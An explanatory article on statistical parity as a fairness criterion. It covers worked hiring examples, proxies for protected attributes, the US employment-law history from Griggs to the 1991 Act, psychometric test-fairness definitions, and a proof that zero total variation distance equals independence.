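# Statistical parity as a fairness criterion

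## Selection rates, base rates and independence

Statistical parity is a fairness criterion for decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. A decision rule meets the criterion when every group receives each possible decision at the same rate, so if 30% of men get a loan, about 30% of women do too. The rates are calculated the same way whether the decisions come from a computer program trained on past records or a personnel manager with a checklist.

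The groups come from a protected attribute (A), a characteristic such as race, sex, religion or disability. The rule takes other facts about each person, called features, and produces a prediction (Ŷ), such as hire or reject. The term "prediction" comes from machine learning, where a program guesses a true outcome (Y) that isn't yet known. For example, it guesses whether a borrower will repay, and a lender acts on the guess. Many programs first produce a number, the score (R), and a cut-off then turns it into a decision. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the FICO credit score as its example. A higher score means repayment is more likely, and the lender approves everyone above some cut-off.

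A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable prediction, and its base rate is the share whose true outcome is favourable. Selection rates describe the decision maker's choices, so calculating them takes only a list of decisions and a record of who belongs to which group. Base rates describe the applicants themselves and often have to be estimated, because an employer, for example, never learns how the people it turned away would have done the job.

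### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer with 340 places. The true outcome is whether an applicant is qualified, and the prediction is whether the employer selects that applicant.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| Selected | 240 | 100 | 340 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 25% | 34% |

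The selection rates differ by 15 percentage points, and group 2's rate divided by group 1's is 25/40, or 0.625. This employer therefore does not satisfy statistical parity, which requires a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

When a rule selects very few people, the difference between two groups' selection rates can be small even though their ratio is large. In a blog introduction to statistical parity, Kun made up a deliberately silly rule for US census records that predicts a high income only for people whose country of origin is India. The rule selects about 0.3% of the records, and the selection rates of men and women differ by only 0.3 percentage points, which Kun takes as no significant bias. But women make up about a third of the census records, so the rates must be roughly 0.41% for men and 0.10% for women, which makes a man about four times as likely as a woman to get the favourable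 prediction.

Judging whether the employer picked the right people requires two other measures, the true positive rate (the share of qualified applicants selected) and the false positive rate (the share of unqualified applicants selected). The table above does not contain enough information to calculate them. Suppose that 210 of the 240 people selected from group 1 are qualified, and 72 of the 100 from group 2. The true positive rates are then 210/300 = 70% and 72/120 = 60%, and the false positive rates are 30/300 and 28/280, both 10%.

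A group's selection rate is a weighted average of these two rates, with the base rate supplying the weights:

selection rate = (true positive rate × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For group 1 this gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40, and for group 2 it gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. (The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) expresses the selection rate in counts, as true positives plus false positives, divided by the total number of people.) The formula helps to locate the source of a gap. If the employer recognised 70% of qualified people in group 2, as it does in group 1, group 2's selection rate would rise to 28%. On these assumed figures, 3 of the 15 percentage points come from the employer being worse at recognising qualified people in group 2, and the other 12 come from the difference in base rates.

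*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, works through real data on COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which judges in Broward County, Florida, used in bail decisions. Among 5,278 defendants, 57.6% of Black and 33.1% of White defendants scored 5 or above, which the text counts as high risk. The shares who reoffended within two years, as measured by re-arrest, were 52.3% and 39.1%. The gap in predictions was therefore 24.5 points, and the gap in recorded outcomes was 13.2 points. The "positive" prediction here is unfavourable, as is usual when a program predicts risk. If the favourable prediction is counted instead, the selection rates are 42.4% and 66.9%, and the base rates are 47.7% and 60.9%. The size of each gap stays the same, but the ratio between the groups' rates changes, and so do the meanings of "true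 positive" and "false positive".

### Independence

Two variables are independent when knowing one of them does not change the probabilities of the other. Rolls of two separate dice are independent. Height and shoe size are not. For the prediction and the protected attribute, independence means that for every prediction y and every group a,

P(Ŷ = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y) × P(A = a)

The left side is the share of all applicants who belong to group a and receive prediction y. The right side is the share expected if group and prediction were unrelated.

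In the example, 34% of the 1,000 applicants get a place and 60% belong to group 1. If selection were independent of group, 0.34 × 0.60 = 20.4% of all applicants, or 204 people, would be selected members of group 1. The actual number is 240. For group 2, the expected number is 0.34 × 0.40 × 1,000 = 136, and the actual number is 100. The expected numbers of rejections are 396 in group 1 and 264 in group 2, and the actual numbers are 360 and 300. All four counts differ from their expected values by 36 because the group sizes and the number of places are fixed, so each extra place for one group leaves one fewer for the other.

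Independence is symmetric, so a violation can be described in either direction. Learning that an applicant belongs to group 2 lowers the probability of selection from 34% to 25%. Learning that an applicant was selected lowers the probability that they belong to group 2 from 40% to 29% (100 out of 340). *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the second direction to describe statistical parity in words, saying that the people who receive a positive classification and those who receive a negative one each have the same demographics as the population as a whole. For a yes-or-no decision the two descriptions are equivalent, and the proof is given with the formal definition.

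With 340 places, independence holds only if 204 go to group 1 and 136 to group 2, a selection rate of 34% in each. The employer would have to move 36 places from group 1 to group 2. If the number of places can change, the employer could instead select 160 people from group 2, which would match group 1's rate of 40% but require 60 more places, or select only 150 from group 1, which would match group 2's rate of 25%. All three options satisfy statistical parity, which provides no basis for choosing among them. It also does not determine which 136 members of group 2 should get the places, and it does not take into account the numbers of qualified applicants, 300 and 120.

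When there are only a few decisions, a failure of independence may be due to chance. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, illustrate their measure with ten job applicants, five men and five women, of whom the firm accepts four men and two women. Women make up half the pool and 60% of applicants succeed, so under independence successful women would be 30% of the pool, but they are only 20%. The gap in selection rates is 40 points, yet with five people in each group, chance could easily produce it. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the gap is only 15 points, but it is almost five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation.

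Independence also applies to scores. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, points out that if a score is independent of the protected attribute, any single cut-off applied to everyone yields equal selection rates. Equal selection rates at one cut-off do not, however, imply that the score is independent. Two groups may have equal shares above a score of 650 and very unequal shares above 700, so a lender who satisfies statistical parity can violate it by raising the cut-off.

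### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

In computer science, fairness through unawareness, or fairness through blindness, means keeping the attribute from the person or system making the decision, for example by removing names and sexes from résumés or dropping the race column from the data. It does not guarantee equal selection rates, because other features can stand in for the missing one.

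The employer in the example could produce the same table without knowing anyone's group. It could look only at where applicants live, and pick half of those from the north of the city and a tenth of those from the south.

| | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: selected | Group 2: applicants | Group 2: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 450 | 225 | 150 | 75 |
| South | 150 | 15 | 250 | 25 |
| Total | 600 | 240 | 400 | 100 |

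Within each district the two groups do equally well, but the overall rates are 40% and 25% because three quarters of group 1 live in the north and fewer than two fifths of group 2 do. A feature that carries information about the protected attribute in this way is a proxy. Home address is the standard example in hiring, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) uses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds names on résumés. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) mentions language use and school grades, which look harmless and are useful for prediction in their own right.

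Features that are each weak proxies for a person's group can together predict it accurately. As *Classification* explains, visiting the website Pinterest was only slightly more common among women than men in the United States, far too slightly to guess anyone's sex from it, but a whole browsing history contains many such hints. Suppose two groups are equally large and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of n features, which are normally distributed and independent within each group. The best possible guess of a person's group is then right with probability Φ(0.1 × √n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 54% with one feature, 84% with a hundred and 98% with four hundred.

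Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding, meaning that the data still contain the protected attribute after someone has deleted the column that names it. If the attribute helps to predict the outcomes in the training data, a learning program trained without the attribute will use whatever combination of other features substitutes for it, because that reduces the program's errors. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it.

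The effect of deleting the protected attribute on the gap in selection rates varies by dataset. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees, which sort people by a sequence of simple questions, on four datasets with and without the attribute, and measured the gap each time.

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute (points) | Gap without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prestigious occupations, Dutch census of 2001 | 34.9 | 17.9 |
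| Violent crime in US communities | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| Credit applicants in Germany | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| High incomes, US census | 16.5 | 16.7 |

In the Dutch data, where the program predicted whether people held prestigious occupations and the attribute was sex, deletion removed about half the gap, leaving 18 points. In the US income data, also with sex as the attribute, deletion did not reduce the gap.

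Some teaching examples suggest that deleting the protected attribute widens the gap between groups. In a simulation of 5,000 people, Stanford MSE 125 compares a model that uses the attribute with one that does not, and the gap in average predictions grows from 10.5 to 14.7 points. But the second model also loses a feature that represents a person's actual ability to repay, which does not differ between the groups in this simulation. It is left with only a proxy that mixes ability with group membership. By a rough calculation from the simulation's equations, a model that lost only the attribute and kept both the ability measure and the proxy would show a gap of about 4 points. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a gap remains after deletion, but weaker evidence that deletion widens it.

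*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) reports an experiment on census data that removed both the sensitive attributes and their proxies, the features that correlated highly with them. A program could still predict the sensitive attributes well from the remaining features. The paper attributes this to non-linear proxies, which a simple correlation does not detect. Every classifier in the experiment also became less accurate, because features that reveal a person's group often also help predict the outcome.

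Deletion also makes it impossible to compute the selection rates if nobody records the attribute at all. Many US lenders, for example, do not record race. According to *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021), the usual solution is to estimate the attribute from other data, for instance with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from surname and address. But a proxy trained only to maximize accuracy can still badly distort the measured gap between the groups.

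## 1964 to 1991: unequal selection rates in employment law and test theory

US employers began comparing selection rates by race and sex because of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII of the Act prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Many employers chose workers with written tests, and it was unclear whether the Act allowed a test that white applicants passed more often than Black applicants. The Senate had added a clause that lets an employer use a professionally developed ability test if it "is not designed, intended or used to discriminate". An employer with no discriminatory purpose could arguably still "use" a test to discriminate if the test screened out mostly Black applicants. Garrow (2014), in *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, cites an early law review comment suggesting that this wording could let a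 court rule against even an unbiased test.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Before the Act, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina let Black employees work only in its labour department. According to Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, the best-paid worker there earned less than the worst-paid worker in any other department. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for the better departments. It dropped the racial restriction when Title VII took effect in mid-1965 but kept the diploma rule. Workers without a diploma could qualify instead by scoring at the national median on two standardized aptitude tests, according to EBSCO. Black people in that part of the state were far less likely than white people to have finished high school, so the diploma rule still kept many of them out even though it did not mention race.

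In March 1966, thirteen Black labourers at one plant complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that Title VII had created. The EEOC could investigate and try to persuade an employer but could not order changes, so the workers sued that October. Their lawyers planned to call Robert L. Thorndike, an educational psychologist at Columbia University, as their expert witness. Garrow reports that Thorndike became unavailable at the last minute and that they had to find an industrial psychologist instead. Thorndike published one of the main definitions of fair test use in 1971, the year the Supreme Court decided the case.

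The appeals court had found that Duke Power adopted its requirements without intending to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion, which appears in edited form in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), extends Title VII to practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". If a requirement excludes Black applicants at a substantially higher rate, the employer must show that it is related to job performance. Duke Power could not meet this standard, which Burger called "business necessity". The company had never properly studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted good work, and employees with neither were performing satisfactorily and making progress in the departments concerned.

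The decision did not require equal selection rates. Burger wrote that Congress had not intended "to guarantee a job to every person regardless of qualifications", and that employers could keep using tests that were a reasonable measure of job performance. The employer in the running example, who selects 40% of group 1 and 25% of group 2, violates statistical parity. Under *Griggs*, that employer would have to justify the test that produced the gap, but could lawfully keep using it if there were good evidence that it measured job performance.

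### Cleary, Thorndike and Darlington

Psychologists were meanwhile trying to define a fair test mathematically. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces this work and compares it with the fairness criteria that computer scientists proposed decades later. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first formal definition of test bias in 1966. She used a regression line, the straight line that best predicts performance from test scores, and called a test biased if a single line for everyone consistently predicted too high or too low for some group. Suppose a score of 60 predicts a grade average of 2.5, but Black students with that score average 2.8. The prediction is too low for them, and a college that relies on it will turn away Black students who would have done better than some of the white students it admits.

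Cleary compared college grades with scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they got. Neither result concerns selection rates. A test can satisfy Cleary's definition even if one group scores far below another, as long as that group's later performance is lower by the amount the regression line predicts.

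Thorndike thought that fairness depended on how an institution used a test to select people. Thorndike's criterion requires the number of people selected from a group, divided by the number who would succeed, to be the same for every group. In the running example, the employer selects 240 people from group 1, which has 300 qualified applicants, and 100 from group 2, which has 120. The ratios are 0.80 and 0.83, so the employer comes close to satisfying the criterion, with a small discrepancy in favour of group 2. Exact compliance would give about 243 of the 340 places to group 1 and 97 to group 2, whereas statistical parity requires 204 and 136. Thorndike's criterion makes the ratio of selection rates equal to the ratio of base rates, which is 30/50 = 0.6 here, so it agrees with statistical parity only when the base rates are equal.

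A weakness of Thorndike's criterion is that it depends on someone's definition of success. *A Note on the Determination of "Acceptable" Performance in Thorndike's Standard of Fair Selection* shows that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, a suitable definition can make any disparity in selection fit the criterion. An employer could therefore justify a much wider gap just by raising its standard for acceptable performance. Suppose performance follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and group 2's average is half a standard deviation lower. If "acceptable" means no more than one standard deviation below group 1's average, 84% of group 1 and 69% of group 2 qualify, and the criterion requires a ratio of selection rates of 0.82. If it means at least one standard deviation above that average, 16% and 7% qualify, and the required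 ratio is 0.42.

Also in 1971, Richard Darlington put the competing ideas into one notation, which describes a test by three correlations: between group and performance (ρ_AY), between score and performance (ρ_RY), and between group and score (ρ_AR). A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Each definition of a fair test specifies what ρ_AR should be.

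| Definition of a fair test | Required ρ_AR | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's: group adds nothing to the score in predicting performance | ρ_AY / ρ_RY | 0.33 |
| Thorndike's: group is as closely related to score as to performance | ρ_AY | 0.20 |
| Equal performers: group has no correlation with score once performance is held fixed | ρ_AY × ρ_RY | 0.12 |
| Zero correlation: group has no correlation with score | 0 | 0 |

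Two of the formulas come from setting a partial correlation (a correlation with a third variable held fixed) to zero. With score held fixed, the partial correlation between group and performance is proportional to ρ_AY − ρ_AR × ρ_RY. This is zero when ρ_AR = ρ_AY / ρ_RY, which is Cleary's definition. With performance held fixed, the partial correlation between group and score is proportional to ρ_AR − ρ_AY × ρ_RY. This is zero when ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY, which is the equal-performers definition.

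The last column treats the employer's decision as a score of 1 for selection and 0 for rejection. The correlation is 0.20 between group and qualification, and 0.60 between selection and qualification. The actual correlation between group and selection is 0.16, so the employer meets none of the four definitions. The column is only an illustration, because Darlington's formulas are not exactly equivalent to conditions on probabilities unless the variables are normally distributed.

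Under Cleary's definition, a less accurate test must have a higher correlation with group. If ρ_AY is 0.2 and the test's correlation with performance falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the required correlation with group rises from 0.25 to 0.5. A test whose correlation with performance is below 0.2 cannot satisfy the definition, because the required correlation would exceed 1. Under the equal-performers definition, the same change lowers the required correlation from 0.16 to 0.08. The correlation required by Thorndike's definition is always the geometric mean of the other two. Darlington called it a compromise and warned that a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

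These three definitions agree if the test predicts performance perfectly or if group and performance are uncorrelated. In the second case, all three require zero correlation between group and score, so they agree with the zero-correlation definition too. When the groups differ in performance, only the zero-correlation definition requires that their scores not differ. Darlington called this definition "starkly simple" and discussed it only briefly.

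Hutchinson and Mitchell identify zero correlation as the forerunner of what computer scientists call demographic parity, another name for statistical parity. For scores, zero correlation is the weaker condition, because with two groups it requires only that their average scores be equal. Suppose both groups average 50 on a normally distributed test, with standard deviations of 15 and 10. A cut-off of 65 selects 16% of the first group and 7% of the second, although the correlation is zero. For a yes-or-no decision about two groups, the two conditions are equivalent, because the average of the 0s and 1s is the selection rate. Writers on testing also discussed a quota model, in which each group receives a specified share of the places. If that share is the group's share of applicants, the quota model is statistical parity.

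### Why the search for one criterion ended

Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that a fair selection procedure should give every group the same true positive rate. Robert Linn described, but did not recommend, a requirement that the people selected from each group be equally likely to succeed. Flaugher (1973) explained the models of Cleary, Cole, Thorndike and Darlington to a non-technical audience in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*.

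The running example shows why it was hard to choose between them, since people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about which group is treated unfairly. The employer selects 70% of the qualified people in group 1 and 60% of those in group 2, so by Cole's criterion it treats group 2 unfairly. But 87.5% of the people it selects from group 1 are qualified, compared with 72% from group 2, which by Linn's criterion suggests that the employer is more lenient towards group 2. Group 2 also has a slight advantage by Thorndike's criterion, but a large disadvantage by statistical parity.

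In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued that the group criteria were not viable in practice and could permit the discrimination they were supposed to correct. They wanted institutions to state how much they valued different outcomes, such as admitting a disadvantaged student who succeeds, and then to maximize expected utility. Darlington had similarly suggested in 1971 that test users choose a number for how much predictive accuracy they would give up for diversity. Linn wrote in the 1976 issue that every model had built-in values, which people needed to discuss explicitly.

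Research on mathematical definitions of fair selection largely stopped after that issue. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the conflict between the criteria and to the recognition that statistics could not settle it. Their explanation fits what the participants wrote at the time, and Cole still held in 2001 that decades of research had produced no analysis that could unequivocally show a test to be fair. Test makers turned to a narrower question, whether people of equal ability from different groups do equally well on a given test item. They could answer it with their own data because they usually took the score on the whole test as the measure of ability, but this method cannot detect a bias that affects all items alike.

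### The four-fifths rule

Government agencies still had to decide which employers to investigate. On 25 August 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice published common rules in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (EEOC, 1978). These Uniform Guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which California had used in its own guidelines in 1972. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths as such evidence (EEOC, 2024).

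To apply the rule, an employer calculates each group's selection rate, then divides each of the others by the highest to get its impact ratio. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* gives an example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

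In the running example, the impact ratio is 25/40 = 0.625, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. With 340 places, the employer could satisfy the rule by selecting 221 people from group 1 and 119 from group 2, for rates of 36.8% and 29.8% and a ratio of 0.81. This would move 19 places from group 1 to group 2, compared with 36 for exact parity. The rule is therefore a loose version of statistical parity that allows the ratio of selection rates to fall as low as 0.8.

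An employer with adverse impact has to produce evidence that its selection procedure is valid, such as a study showing that test scores predict job performance, while other employers generally do not. The agencies look first at the whole hiring process, so one stage can offset another. Suppose a test passes 60% of group 1 and 42% of group 2, a ratio of 0.70, and the employer then hires 50% of those who pass from group 1 and 60% of those who pass from group 2. The overall hiring rates are 30% and about 25%, a ratio of 0.84, so the agencies would not normally ask the employer to validate the test.

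Employers also have to keep records of applicants by race and sex, whereas many lenders never record race. If an employer fails to keep these records and a group makes up a smaller share of its workforce than of the local labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

The EEOC calls the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies. It does not permit employers to discriminate up to a limit of 20%. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio of selection rates can be close to 1 even if rejection rates differ greatly. In one EEOC example, an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which is assumed to disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would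 find adverse impact despite the high ratio.

### The sampling problem

The impact ratio does not depend on the number of applicants, but the reliability of the evidence does. A standard way to check is to divide the gap in selection rates by its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when the groups have equal chances of selection.

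| Selected from group 1 | Selected from group 2 | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 240 of 600 | 100 of 400 | 0.625 | 4.9 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

In the smallest case the gap is 15 percentage points, the same as in the running example, and the employer fails the four-fifths rule. But chance could easily explain the result, and moving one place from group 1 to group 2 would raise the ratio to 0.89. In the largest case the employer passes the rule comfortably, although a gap of that size would arise by chance only about once in 200 times.

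The guidelines allow exceptions on both sides of the 0.8 threshold. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged members of a group from applying. With a large enough applicant pool, a difference of two percentage points can be statistically significant, but someone still has to judge whether it matters in practice. For small employers, the agencies can look at results over a longer period or at the same procedure elsewhere. The EEOC gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher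 than the white rate, so the agencies would not assume adverse impact without other evidence.

With few applicants, significance tests miss most real differences in selection rates. If an employer's true selection rates were 50% and 35%, a test on 20 applicants from each group would detect the difference only about one time in six. The agencies gave this as their reason for relying mainly on the four-fifths rule. But in samples this small, the rule often flags differences that are due to chance. If 20 applicants from each group all had a 50% chance of selection, one group's rate would still fall below four fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. Both methods need more data than this to reliably distinguish a fair employer from an unfair one.

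### Quotas and the 1991 Act

An employer can avoid challenges to its selection rates by hiring from each group in proportion to its share of applicants. The Supreme Court raised this concern in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), about a salmon cannery in Alaska where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other workers were white. The appeals court had let the case proceed on the basis of those percentages alone. The Supreme Court replied that the only practicable option for many employers "would be to adopt racial quotas", as quoted in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department. The percentages were also poor evidence about selection, because they showed who held each kind of job, and calculating a selection rate requires knowing who applied.

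The Court therefore required workers to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. It also ruled that the workers had to persuade the court that the employer's justification failed, while the employer only had to produce some evidence for it. Congress reversed this second ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a practice. A disparate impact claim now has three steps:

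1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less disparate impact.

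The Office of Legal Counsel reads the third step as requiring an "equally effective" alternative, but it added those words to its quotation from the statute. The office argues for a narrow reading of the law, and its opinion is part of the federal government's recent retreat from disparate impact.

Suppose the employer in the running example selects by address and favours the north of the city. Rejected members of group 2 could point to the address rule, which accounts for the whole gap. The employer would then have to explain why living in the north matters for the job. The need to reach the site quickly in an emergency might be a good reason, but the applicants could reply that the employer should ask about travel time instead. The four-fifths rule, which computer scientists later often confused with disparate impact itself, bears only on the first step, the applicants' claim about the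 gap.

The second step largely determines how strongly the law encourages quotas. If an employer can prove at reasonable cost that a good test is job related, it can keep the test and accept unequal selection rates. If proof is expensive or courts demand too much of it, proportional hiring is safer. The 1991 Act put the burden of persuasion on employers, which made it easier for workers to challenge bad tests but also strengthened the incentive to adopt quotas that had worried the Court in *Wards Cove*.

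The same Act banned a practice that came close to statistical parity by design. In 1981 the US Employment Service began reporting applicants' test results as percentiles within their own ethnic group, a method known as race-norming. An applicant who did better than 70% of their own group received a score of 70, which made the score independent of group. In the running example, a cut-off at the 66th percentile would give 204 places to group 1 and 136 to group 2, as statistical parity requires. After 1991 an employer with unequal pass rates could change the test or defend it, but could no longer equalize the rates by adjusting scores by race.

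## 2009 to 2012: the definition with a tolerance, and why zero tolerance means independence

Computer scientists took up the subject in 2009 because of a problem with training data. If an employer's past decisions favoured one group, a program that learns to imitate those decisions will favour it too. Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy presented the problem at a workshop in Miami that December, in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009). They looked for an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute, such as sex. Calders and Sicco Verwer pursued the same aim in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), which warns that companies applying machine learning naively could face huge fines.

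### The discrimination score

To measure how far a model was from this aim, these researchers subtracted one selection rate from the other:

discrimination = P(Ŷ = + | favoured group) − P(Ŷ = + | deprived group)

The plus sign stands for the favourable prediction. In the running example the score is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. A score of 0 is statistical parity, and a negative score means the group labelled "deprived" gets the favourable prediction more often.

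Despite its name, the score does not show why the rates differ. It is 0.15 whether the employer used a well-validated test or picked people by address. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, preferred the word "unfairness", partly because data miners often use "discrimination" to mean telling one class from another.

According to Kamishima and colleagues, Calders and Verwer calculated the score on US census records, with high income as the favourable prediction. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, giving a score of 0.19. They then trained naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. Its predictions had a score of 0.34 with sex as a feature and 0.28 without it, so the gap was much wider than in the data even when the model could not use sex.

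Kamishima and colleagues attribute the widening to the tendency of learning programs to ignore rare patterns, since women with high incomes were the smallest category in the data. Naive Bayes probably also contributes, because it treats marital status and position in the household as separate evidence. The two overlap heavily, so it counts the same information twice. The decision trees that Kamiran and Calders trained on US income data had gaps of less than 17 points, so the widening is not inevitable.

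Kamiran and Calders compared the two rates by their difference because it has a clear meaning and appears in the standard statistical tests, but they conceded that similar arguments exist for using a ratio or mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Kamishima and colleagues used it as their main measure. In the running example, it is about 0.018 bits, while identifying an applicant's group takes 0.97 bits on average, so knowing the decision provides a little under 2% of the information needed. The figure is accurate, but few managers or judges could interpret it, whereas they could easily understand rates of 40% and 25%.

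### Definition 3.1

The discrimination score covers two groups and a yes-or-no prediction. In 2011 Dwork and colleagues gave a more general definition, which allows any number of possible predictions and a stated amount of inequality.

Their decision rule, M, gives each person a probability of receiving each possible prediction. An ordinary rule uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, but a rule can also include a lottery. For a group S, averaging these probabilities over all the members gives a distribution μ_S, which lists the share of the group expected to receive each prediction. For group 2 in the running example, μ is 25% selection and 75% rejection. Definition 3.1 then says that M satisfies statistical parity between S and T up to bias ε if

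D_tv(μ_S, μ_T) ≤ ε

"Bias" here means the tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as parity. D_tv is the total variation distance. To calculate it for two distributions P and Q, take the difference between their probabilities for each prediction, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the sum:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Suppose the employer in the running example puts some of the people it does not select on a waiting list.

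| Prediction | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 40% | 25% | +15 |
| Waiting list | 25% | 20% | +5 |
| Rejection | 35% | 55% | −20 |

The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20. Each column adds up to 100%, so the positive and negative differences between the groups must have the same total size, here 20 points. Halving the sum avoids counting the same discrepancy twice.

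The distance is also the largest gap between the groups for any set of predictions. The set with the largest gap contains every prediction that group 1 receives more often. In the table, these are a place and the waiting list, which together go to 65% of group 1 and 45% of group 2. Adding rejection to the set, or removing either of the others, would narrow the gap. Dwork and colleagues use this set in a proof to reduce a rule with many possible predictions to a rule with two, while keeping the distance between the groups the same.

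With only two predictions, the formula reduces to the absolute difference in selection rates. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, the rejection rates are 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, which differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. The distance is therefore

½ × (|p₁ − p₂| + |p₂ − p₁|) = |p₁ − p₂|

This is the absolute value of the discrimination score, and it explains why many textbooks mention only one of the two predictions. In the Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, de Raaij (2026) requires equal rates of the prediction 1 and adds in a footnote that equal rates of 0 follow, since the two probabilities sum to 1.

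The distance depends on how finely the predictions are categorized. Merging the waiting list with rejection lowers it from 0.20 to 0.15. In other cases, merging can hide the difference between groups entirely. Suppose a bank approves 30% of each group, but two thirds of the approved applicants in one group get the low interest rate and only one third in the other. The distance is zero if the bank reports only approvals and refusals, and 0.10 if it reports low-rate loans, high-rate loans and refusals. Total variation distance also ignores how good or bad each prediction is. Moving a tenth of a group from the low rate to a slightly higher one can change the distance as much as moving them from the low rate to a refusal.

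### The proof

*Building classifiers with independency constraints* requires independence, while the discrimination score measures a difference in rates. Requiring a difference of zero is equivalent to requiring independence, for any number of groups and predictions.

The total variation distance between every pair of groups is zero exactly when the prediction Ŷ and the protected attribute A are independent. Every group must have at least one member, because an empty group has no selection rate.

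Suppose first that Ŷ and A are independent. By definition, P(Ŷ = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y) × P(A = a) for every prediction y and group a. Dividing both sides by P(A = a) gives

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y)

The left side is the share of group a that receives prediction y. The right side does not depend on a, so the share is the same in every group. All the differences in the distance formula are therefore zero, which makes the distance zero.

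Now suppose that the distance between every pair of groups is zero. A sum of absolute values can be zero only if every term is zero, so each prediction y has a single rate, q(y), that applies to all groups. The rate for the whole population is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by group size:

P(Ŷ = y) = Σ P(A = a) × q(y) = q(y)

The last step holds because the group shares sum to 1. The proportion of the population that belongs to group a and receives prediction y is then

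P(Ŷ = y, A = a) = P(A = a) × q(y) = P(A = a) × P(Ŷ = y)

which is the definition of independence. This completes the proof.

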